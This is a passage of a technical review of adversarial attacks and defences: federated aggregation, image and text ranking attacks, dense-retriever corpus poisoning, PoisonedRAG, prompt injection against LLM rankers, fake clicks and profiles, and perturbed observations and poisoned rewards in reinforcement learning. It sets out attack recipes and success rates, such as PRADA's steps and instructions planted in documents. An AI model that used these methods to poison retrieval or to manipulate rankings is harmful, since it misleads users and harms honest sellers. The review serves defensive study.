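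Giving larger centres more weight raised the accuracy of plain averaging to 54.8%, but made the median useless as a defence. The largest centre had more than half of the total weight, so it always determined the weighted median and the other five had practically no influence. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12% under most of the attacks. Malkani also trained models without the largest centre, to separate the effect of an attack from the loss of honest data. Under the unweighted median, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when the centre was absent, and by only another 3.8 when it attacked. Without this comparison, the whole drop could be mistaken for a failure of the defence. The models were all linear, so the numbers might differ for deep networks.

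Screening out large updates causes similar problems. In tests reported by *FUSE* (2026), one such screen rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of updates from the honest participants for whom the model worked worst, and up to 91.7% under one attack. It caught 61.1% to 68.6% of the malicious updates. The study's own method rejected at most 9.7% of those honest updates and caught at least 85.7% of the malicious ones.

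A server can make honest updates more alike by averaging updates in small groups before applying a robust rule. But a single attacker then corrupts its whole group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with groups of two, a rule that could withstand attacks from up to half of the participants may withstand only a quarter, because each attacker can end up in a different group.

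Plain averaging is sometimes a better choice than aggregation rules designed to resist attacks. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who have wrong labels but otherwise follow the rules. Wrong labels can change an update by only a limited amount. If honest updates already differ by about that amount, plain averaging has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned participants and $\xi$ measures how much the honest ones differ. No method that treats all participants alike can improve on that order. The error bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, which is about 1.6 when 10% of participants are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

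In their experiments, one of ten participants had poisoned labels. When each participant held images of only one class, plain averaging gave the highest accuracy on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In that setting, a rule that discards an unusual update may discard everything the model could learn about a class. But when the digits were spread evenly across participants and the model was a linear classifier, plain averaging did noticeably worse than the robust rules. It also offers no protection against a participant who can send arbitrary updates. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much the honest participants differ and on whether an attacker controls only the labels or the update itself.

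## Attacks on ranking and search, and the defences

An attacker may need only their own web page to mislead a search engine, whereas misleading a federated model requires joining its training. Since only the order of the scores matters, a small gain may be enough to move the page above its nearest rivals. If four pages score 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, a gain of 0.04 moves the last page into third place, and a gain of 0.08 moves it into first.

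Narrow gaps like these are common near the top of a ranking, where all the candidates suit the query fairly well. Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Some count any rise in position, while others require a place in the top ten or first place, so their success rates are hard to compare.

### Moving an image up or down the results

In image search, a network turns the query and every candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then ranks the candidates by their distance $d$ from the query. An attacker can't follow the gradient of a candidate's position, because positions change in whole steps. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, therefore compare the candidate with each rival separately, an approach they first published in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020).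 To raise an altered candidate $\tilde c$ for a set of queries $Q$, they minimize

$$L(\tilde c) = \sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\big[d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x)\big]_+,$$

where $X$ contains all the candidates and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker's image is 0.8 from the query and three rivals are at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the loss is $0.3+0.1+0=0.4$. The third rival adds nothing because the image already beats it. To push a competitor's image down, the attacker reverses the signs inside the brackets.

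An attacker who can alter the query image instead, for example by intercepting a shopper's photograph, can raise a set of candidates $C$ by minimizing

$$L(\tilde q) = \sum_{c\in C}\sum_{x\in X}\big[d(\tilde q,c)-d(\tilde q,x)\big]_+.$$

Both attacks use PGD to find the perturbation. On a collection of car photographs, changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255 moved a randomly chosen candidate from the middle of the ranking to the top 0.5% for one query. When the attack targeted ten queries at once, the candidate reached only the top 26.6% on average, since one image can't be close to several queries that are far apart. Pushing images down was just as easy, and candidates from the top 1% fell almost to the bottom.

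Altering the query changes its distance to every candidate and may fill the results with unrelated images. Zhou and colleagues added a term that keeps the original top results near the top. On handwritten digits, with a large perturbation budget of 77/255, the attack moved a candidate from the middle of the ranking to the top 3.7% without this term, but only to the top 29.2% with it.

As a defence, they adapted adversarial training to embeddings. Ordinary training uses triplets of a query $q$, a matching image $p$ and a non-matching image $n$, with the loss

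$$\big[\beta + d(q,p) - d(q,n)\big]_+,$$

which is zero once the matching image is closer by at least $\beta$, here 0.2. Training directly on the most harmful perturbations made the examples so hard that the network could collapse, giving every image nearly the same embedding. Their 2020 defence instead moved each image's embedding as far as possible in any direction, but the resulting gradients often pointed the wrong way. The 2021 version, called anti-collapse triplet, perturbs $p$ and $n$ to bring their embeddings together, then trains the network to separate them. At worst the two embeddings coincide and the loss is $\beta$, so no example becomes impossibly hard.

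The table shows results for product photographs with a budget of 8/255. Positions are percentages of the full ranking, with 0% at the top.

| Measure | No defence | 2020 defence | Anti-collapse triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result correct, no attack | 62.9% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| Position after an attack to raise a mid-ranked image | 0.1% | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| Position after an attack to lower a top-1% image | 99.3% | 43.6% | 10.5% |
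| Original first result still in the top four after an attack | 0.0% | 3.8% | 15.3% |

The defence prevents most of the large falls, but it does little to protect the exact order of the top results, which is what users see. It also makes ordinary searches much less accurate. On bird photographs, the share of correct first results fell from 53.9% to 27.5%.

### Replacing words in a document

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, but they can replace it with a synonym. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, did this against rankers built on BERT, an early language model that many search systems adapted. Their attacker sees only the order of the results and proceeds as follows:

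1. Send many queries to the target, and train a substitute ranker to put the target's first result above the rest.
2. Use the substitute's gradients to find the words that most affect the ranking, up to 50 in a document.
3. Run PGD on the embeddings of those words, ignoring for now whether the results correspond to real words.
4. For each word, pick the synonym closest to its perturbed embedding, submit the edited document to the real ranker, and keep the change only if the document rises.

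Wu and colleagues tested their attack, PRADA, on documents ranked between 11th and 100th. It raised the rank of 96.7% of full web documents by changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of short passages by changing 7.8%. Keyword stuffing, which repeats the query's words, raised 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the passages, but it is much easier to notice. Human judges thought 85% of the PRADA documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the stuffed documents. A spam detector caught 7% to 19% of the PRADA documents, depending on its threshold, and at least 81% of the stuffed ones.

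The 96.7% success rate includes documents that rose by only one place. Most of this success seems to come from trial and error in step 4. When Wu and colleagues replaced the PGD perturbation in step 3 with a random one, the attack still raised 94.7% of documents. When they skipped the synonym list and the check against the real ranker, the attack raised only 39.6%. A search engine might therefore block much of the attack by limiting how often someone can resubmit a page and see its new position.

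Newer attacks use language models to write the misleading text. *Led to Mislead* (2026) trains one to add content that raises a document's rank while keeping the text fluent and close to its original meaning. This attack outperformed earlier ones on three search benchmarks, and the text also worked against rankers based on language models.

### Certified top-K robustness

A ranker has certified top-$K$ robustness for a query if a proof shows that no document ranked below position $K$ can enter the top $K$, whichever $R$ of its words the attacker changes. An earlier method, CertDR, gave such guarantees only if the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) removed this requirement with a version of randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of a document, hides a random share of the words in each, and averages the copies' scores.

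A changed word can affect a copy's score only if it is visible there. If the document has $T$ words and each copy shows $k$ of them, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}.$$

The attack can therefore raise the average score by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the attacked document's average score in those copies. The top $K$ is safe if document $K$ leads document $K+1$ by at least that much. For a 60-word passage with 90% of the words hidden, $\Delta$ is 0.10 for one changed word and 0.28 for three. If $\beta$ is 0.6, certifying the top $K$ against one changed word requires a lead of at least 0.06. The pages that scored 0.62 and 0.60 are too close to certify against even one changed word.

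Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also report certificates for more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. These figures need rechecking, because the printed theorem multiplies the bound by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, a factor that the derivation doesn't justify. For the 60-word passage, this factor is about one in 50 million, so using it would make almost any lead look safe. Without it, withstanding changes to 30% of the words would require a lead of about 0.54. Liu and colleagues also estimate $\beta$ from the original document, although the attacker's new words could score higher. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would be safe but require even larger leads.

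The method's performance against actual attacks doesn't depend on the theorem. On a standard search benchmark, keyword stuffing had a top-ten success rate of 92.9% against an undefended BERT ranker, and PRADA had 78.6%. Hiding 60% of the words reduced both to 33.3%, and hiding 90% reduced them to 11.9% and 23.8% respectively. With 60% hidden, the quality of ordinary rankings barely changed. However, the percentages are consistent with only about 42 cases per attack, and nobody had adapted the attacks to random masking. The ranker also has to score dozens of copies of each document.

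Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only changes to documents already in the ranking, and an attacker may find it easier to add new ones.

### Passages planted in a searchable collection

Many search systems first use a dense retriever, which compares the embedding of a query with the embeddings of millions of passages and returns the closest. On sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit, anyone can add a passage. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for a passage $a$ that the retriever would return for many unrelated queries. They maximized its average similarity to a set of sample queries:

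$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_q(q)^\top E_p(a),$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ compute the embeddings of queries and passages. This equals the similarity between the passage and the average query, so a single passage works best when the queries' embeddings have much in common. To cover more varied queries, Zhong and colleagues sorted them into groups and wrote one passage for each group. They started from an ordinary passage and replaced one token at a time, using gradients to predict which replacement would help most. After 5,000 steps, the passage was usually gibberish.

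The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for new questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries and 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled queries | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
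| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every dense retriever in the main comparison. Passages written for Contriever using these questions also worked in other collections and appeared in the results for 94.1% of questions about finance. When every passage had to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, ten passages still appeared in the results for 59.6% of the questions.

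However, the passages almost never worked against a different retriever, so the attacker needed the target's weights. The attack failed against BM25, an older method that matches exact words. None of the planted passages reached BM25's top 20, and the best passage the attack found for one group of queries was the word "what" repeated 50 times. The attacker also needs realistic sample queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assumed access to a complete training set of them.

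Later work has reduced attackers' need for access to a model's weights. *TROPT* (2026) used random search instead of gradients to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can only query. Ten passages optimized for a targeted set of queries achieved success rates between 72% and 76% against this model and an open one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested newer retrievers built from large language models, using attacks with access to the weights, and found that robustness varied greatly with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted passages.

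### Changing the answer as well as the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a retriever has found. A planted passage must therefore be retrieved and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the passage into two parts, one for each task. If the attacker doesn't know the retriever, the first part is the target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". The second is a short text, written by a language model, that supports a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". With five such passages per question in a collection of 2.68 million texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

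*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks, which worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them. Many real systems also have a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each retrieved passage together and keeps only the best few. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a system using Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The attack succeeded 72.6% of the time without a reranker and 34.8% with one. The researchers trained the reranker only on harmless examples, but they also added the question to every candidate passage, which cancelled the advantage of passages that already contained it.

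Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. They told a language model to write passages that state the false answer immediately, read like an encyclopedia, add plausible context and stay on the subject. These passages succeeded 63.0% of the time. An attacker who knew the reranker's weights could raise this to 72.2% by changing about five characters per passage, though on another dataset these edits made no difference. A single planted passage succeeded 58.6% of the time.

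Rewording each question before the search reduced the 72.2% only to 63.8%, so the attacker needn't guess the exact wording. A defence called TrustRAG reduced it to 48.0% but made the system take about five times as long to answer. Without any attack, the test system answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly. A stronger model might more often detect that a passage contradicts what it learned in training.

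### Language models as rankers

A language model can also rank documents by comparing them according to written instructions. This creates another weakness, since a document can contain instructions too. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two kinds of inserted instruction. One tells the model to name the document containing it as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance so that this document wins. They added an instruction to a document that the model had not chosen, then asked the model to choose again. When GPT-4.1-mini compared two documents, it switched to the altered one 99.0% of the time with the first kind and every time with the second.

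Larger models were generally easier to manipulate. In tests with two documents, the attack that redefined relevance succeeded 3.3% of the time on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and 98.2% of the time on the 14-billion version. The smallest Qwen3 model was an exception, at 75.3%. On Flan-T5, an older model with a different design, the average success rate was only about 3%.

Yin and colleagues also measured the effect on a whole ranking. They took the top 100 BM25 results, inserted the instruction into every irrelevant document, and had each model rerank all 100. The table shows nDCG@10 (a measure of the quality of the top ten results, with a maximum of 1) when the instruction to name the document was placed at the end of that document.

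| Ranker | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | not tested |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion weights | 0.695 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.716 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.720 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.729 | 0.074 |

Under attack, the larger models ranked far worse than simple word matching. A single seller or website could not normally alter every irrelevant candidate, so the loss of quality would usually be smaller in practice, but an honest seller could still lose first place to one altered listing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring instructions in the documents they rank.

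Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 resists attack because it reads text in both directions, so instructions at the end have less influence. It may also be worse at following unexpected instructions. Even without an attack, it couldn't produce a valid ranked list when asked for one. If that is the reason, its robustness comes from a limitation that developers have since worked to remove.

A filter that looks for commands would miss some attacks. *SCI-Defense* (2026) considers a seller who can edit only their own listing and adds customer testimonials or a passage of apparent reasoning in favour of the product. Such text is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. The paper therefore also requires a defence to leave honest listings alone and to give a reason for each intervention, so that sellers can appeal.

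### False clicks and fake profiles

An attacker can also corrupt the user behaviour from which a system learns its rankings, without changing the candidates themselves. Suppose a shop ranks products by the share of viewers who click on them. A product with 20 clicks from 1,000 views has a rate of 2%. Thirty false views, each with a click, raise this to 4.9%, enough to pass a rival at 4%. The higher position then brings more genuine clicks, so the effect may last after the false ones stop.

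Correcting for position can make this worse. People seldom look far down a list, so some systems give more weight to clicks on low-ranked items. If only 5% of users look at the tenth result, a click there may count as 20 clicks, whether it is genuine or fake.

Fake profiles work in a similar way on recommendation systems that predict a person's taste from similar users. The attacker opens accounts, rates popular items as most people do so that the accounts resemble many real users, and gives the target product five stars. If a system averages the ratings of the ten most similar users, and six of them are fake and the four real ones gave two stars, the prediction rises from 2.0 to 3.8. Attacks on recommenders based on language models can combine several methods. Yin and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Wang and others that simulated several types of user and combined misleading descriptions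 with details copied from popular items.

These are forms of data poisoning in which each account is a separate source. The methods for comparing sources are hard to apply here, because most of them need an honest majority and a fair amount of data from each source. An attacker may be able to open thousands of accounts, and even a genuine user may have rated only a few items. Limiting each account's influence helps only if new accounts are hard to get. If a shop counts ratings only from verified buyers, each false rating costs the attacker the price of a purchase, though a seller who buys their own product gets much of that money back.

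## Reinforcement-learning policies under false observations and poisoned rewards

Unlike a ranking model's mistake on one search query, a policy's mistake changes the situations it faces later. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 per step, so the return, or total reward, is 100. If a wrong action at step 10 ends the task, an attacker who causes that action by altering one observation cuts the return from 100 to 10. Altering one of 100 images shown to a classifier would cause only one error.

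Rare errors also add up. A policy that makes a fatal mistake at 1% of steps gets through all 100 steps without one only 37% of the time, and its average return is 63. The timing of an attack matters too. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can often recover even from badly corrupted observations, but corrupting them on the bridge can make it practically impossible to cross.

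### Early attacks on game-playing agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. One of the algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers treated the agent's preferred action as the correct label and used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely.

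Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack often cut the average score by half or more. That limit is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase the change if the game saved the frame in that format. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values after their conversion to the 0-to-1 scale.

Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels usually did more damage than spreading it across the image. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained agent also worked, though less well, even if that agent had learned with a different algorithm.

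### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

These attacks treated each frame separately. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process to analyse an attacker who plans ahead.

An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to a new state, rewards $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$, such as all sensor readings within $\epsilon$ of the real ones. The agent acts on the false observation $\hat s$, but the environment continues from the true state. For example, the attacker can make a car's navigation system report the wrong position but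 can't move the car.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the worst attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary decision process, except that the attacker makes the decisions. The attacker's action is the false observation, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent's fixed policy is part of the environment. Reinforcement learning can therefore search for the strongest attacker.

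Attackers benefit from planning because the action that does the most harm now may not do the most harm in the long run. An attacker who looks one step ahead might make a robot stumble and lose 3 points, while one who plans might steer it towards a drop, so that it loses nothing at first but 50 points later.

Policies that don't use neural networks can also fail under false observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a small grid with a target and several traps, and an agent whose policy was stored in a lookup table. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with a memory of past observations got an almost perfect score against the same attacker.

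There may be no policy that is best in every state against its strongest attacker. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward under attack. Choosing actions at random still earns some reward, because false observations can't mislead an agent that ignores its observations.

### Attackers that learn

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to attack policies for four simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. The agents had learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The budgets in the table are L-infinity limits on changes to the normalized sensor readings. Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack from the same group, estimates the value of each action and uses gradients to push the agent towards low-value ones.

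| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The negative returns mean that the attacker made the robots move backwards. SA-RL doesn't need the policy's weights, but the attacker has to run the policy many times to learn from it.

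SA-RL also has to choose a change for each of Ant's 111 sensor readings. PA-AD, introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), makes the search easier by splitting it in two. A learned attacker picks a target action for the robot, and a gradient step then finds a false observation that pushes the policy towards that action. Ant has only eight controls, so the attacker has far fewer numbers to choose, but PA-AD needs access to the policy's weights.

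Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks on ordinary PPO policies. On Ant, SA-RL reduced the return from 5,381 to −1,398 and PA-AD reduced it to −3,107. On Hopper, SA-RL reduced the return from 3,081 to 79 and PA-AD reduced it to 823. Since the stronger attack differed between the two environments, a fair test needs both.

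### Smoothing, learned attackers and worst-case values

Adversarial training works much less well for policies than for classifiers when it simply adds perturbed observations to the training data. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps on Hopper, the trained policy had a return of only 174 when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for a policy trained normally.

They had more success with smoothing, which penalizes the policy for changing its action probabilities when an observation changes slightly. This resembles the stability term in TRADES. They justified it with a bound on how much return the strongest attacker can take away:

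$$\text{loss of return} \le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,\max_{s,\,\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $D_{TV}$ measures how much the action probabilities differ, from 0 to 1. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 0.01 for every allowed change.

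Smoothing still worked well in practice. With a budget of 1/255, ten-step PGD reduced an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. A smoothed DQN still scored 21 under attack. In Freeway, the attack reduced the ordinary agent's score from 34 to 0, but the smoothed agent's score fell only from 33.9 to 23.7. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 sensor readings, smoothing also raised the return when there was no attack, from 5,271 to 6,624.

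These tests did not include SA-RL. When Zhang and colleagues added it in 2021, a smoothed Ant policy's return fell to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under Robust Sarsa. Smoothing also can't fix a policy that is a poor choice when observations are unreliable, as in the grid example. On Hopper, the strongest smoothing they tried reduced the return to 1,436 even without an attack.

Their second defence, ATLA, trains the policy against a learned attacker, alternately updating one while the other stays fixed. On Ant, a policy trained this way had a return of only 33 under the worst attack. Giving the policy a memory raised that to 716, and adding smoothing raised it to 3,765. Smoothing accounted for most of the gain on Ant, but the combination did better than smoothing alone. On HalfCheetah, the combined method had a return of 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst attack, compared with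 3,632 and 3,028 for smoothing alone.

Training a second agent takes more computation. WocaR, a method from 2022, instead estimates how badly an attack could turn out. It uses bounds on the policy's outputs, similar to those from interval propagation, to work out which actions an attacker could cause in each state. A separate network then learns the worst-case value $\underline Q$ from the targets

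$$y = R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',\hat a),$$

where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could cause in the next state. If an attacker could make a car either brake, with a worst-case value of 50, or accelerate, with a value of 10, the target uses 10. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values, so it should avoid situations in which a false observation would be disastrous.

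### Why robust training can lower returns

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training, training against the strongest attacker they could compute, and their own method, BARPO, which uses a milder attacker. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | Budget | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
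|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce this return. If the attacker can show only false observations that have the same best action as the true state, a policy can be optimal both with and without attacks. That assumption fails in the grid example, where neighbouring cells have different best moves.

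One explanation for the loss is that optimization becomes harder. A strong attacker makes fragile policies perform very badly, which creates deep valleys that gradient methods have to cross to get from one policy to another. Training can then get stuck at a robust policy with a low return. In a small example with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting points.

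BARPO trains policies against an attacker that aims to change the action probabilities as much as possible instead of lowering the return. It also includes some ordinary training, but training against this milder attacker alone raised returns in the absence of an attack by 75% to 156% over training against the strongest attacker. This suggests that much of the lost return came from how the policies were learning, not from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and performance.

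Schott and colleagues adjust the attack to the situation instead. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it could still achieve

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

If the best possible return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then $\alpha=0.6$ means a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. The attack can then be strong on open ground but must be weak on the bridge. The best achievable returns are unknown for a deep network, so a learned critic estimates the return for 40 attack strengths. The method then looks for the strongest attack that meets the condition.

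The tests used HalfCheetah, mostly with observation changes of up to 0.3 in L2 norm. Training with one fixed attack strength produced policies that were robust mainly at that strength, while training with random strengths gave broader robustness. The new method with $\alpha=0.6$ had higher returns than both at every nonzero strength tested, and it also beat random-strength training when there was no attack. The main experiments used a single gradient step to perturb each observation, so they don't show how these policies would perform against SA-RL or PA-AD.

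### Adversarial importance sampling

Advis, from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimates worst-case returns without an extra network or extra practice runs. It reuses the $N$ episodes already collected for ordinary training:

$$\hat J = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R_i.$$

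Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ approximates the action probabilities under attack. It gives good actions the lowest probability that the bounds on the policy's outputs allow, and bad actions the highest. Suppose an episode with a return of 100 would be half as likely under attack, and one with a return of 20 would be 1.5 times as likely. The ordinary average of the two returns is 60, but the estimate under attack is $(50+30)/2=40$.

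The product becomes unstable in long episodes. If each of 100 actions is 0.9 times as likely under attack, the episode's weight falls to about 0.00003. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and increases the attack budget gradually during training.

Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They had found that the best attack settings against one defence were often ineffective against another. The table gives returns without an attack, then under the worst attack, with the same budgets as before.

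| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Learned attacker (SA-RL) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, though its returns without an attack were lower than those of the other methods in the table. On Walker2d, smoothing did better than Advis when the researchers averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers. That average matters less if a real attacker has the resources to search for the best settings.

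Results for the same defence vary greatly between studies. On HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues found a worst-case return of 2,270 for WocaR, while Andam and colleagues found −89. Andam and colleagues used far more attackers and their own version of the code. They also left out the smoothing term that WocaR normally includes, which probably made WocaR look worse. Neither study compared Advis with BARPO, so it isn't clear which is more robust.

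### The RoAd-RL benchmark

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences that filter observations before they reach a trained policy. They tested 192 configurations, combining six agents, eight defence settings and four attack settings, with "none" included as a defence setting and as an attack setting. The agents either landed a spacecraft in the LunarLander simulation or drove in the Highway simulation. The attack budgets ranged from 0 to 0.05.

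Each score in the table is the average return over these budgets divided by the return without an attack or defence, so 1 means no loss. The training returns come from each agent's best 200 consecutive episodes. SAC is a training algorithm suited to continuous controls.

| Agent and attack | Training return | No defence | Moving average | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, one gradient step | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
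| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 286.0 | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 19.1 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 163.5 | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

The moving average of the last three observations helped on LunarLander, but on Highway it roughly halved the return of the SAC agent, which the attack had barely affected. The detector did far more harm than the attacks. It replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it accepted, so a false alarm can leave the agent acting on an outdated observation.

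The high scores on Highway are weak evidence of robustness, because none of the attacks was planned over multiple time steps or adapted to the defence. On LunarLander, a single-step gradient attack harmed the DQN agent more than ten-step PGD did, possibly because making the preferred action less likely at each time step does not necessarily lower the return.

### What a certificate guarantees for a policy

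The certificates in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues cover one action at a time. For a DQN, bounds on the network's outputs can prove that the chosen action keeps the highest estimated value under every allowed change to the observation. The action certification rate is the share of actions during play for which such a proof exists. For a policy with continuous controls, a certificate gives an upper bound on how far an allowed change to the observation can move the action.

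If the game itself has no randomness and every action in an episode has a certificate, no allowed attack can change that episode. Certifying 99% of the actions guarantees much less. In a 100-step task, an attacker might still change one action, and in the opening example one wrong action reduced the return by 90%. After that action, the agent may also reach states that the test never covered. Certificates for single actions are therefore difficult to turn into a useful guarantee about the return, and the bound used to justify smoothing is usually too loose to help.

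A policy without a certificate can still withstand attacks. One smoothed Pong agent had a certification rate of zero but kept its perfect score of 21 under PGD. Randomized smoothing can also give policies probabilistic guarantees under certain assumptions.

### Altered rewards

An attacker with access to training can alter the rewards instead of the observations. Suppose action A always earns 1 and action B earns 0.6. If the attacker reverses the sign of a share $q$ of A's rewards, A's average reward falls to $1-2q$, so B looks better once $q$ exceeds 20%. More training doesn't help if the share stays the same. Once the agent prefers B, it rarely tries A, so the attacker has few rewards left to alter.

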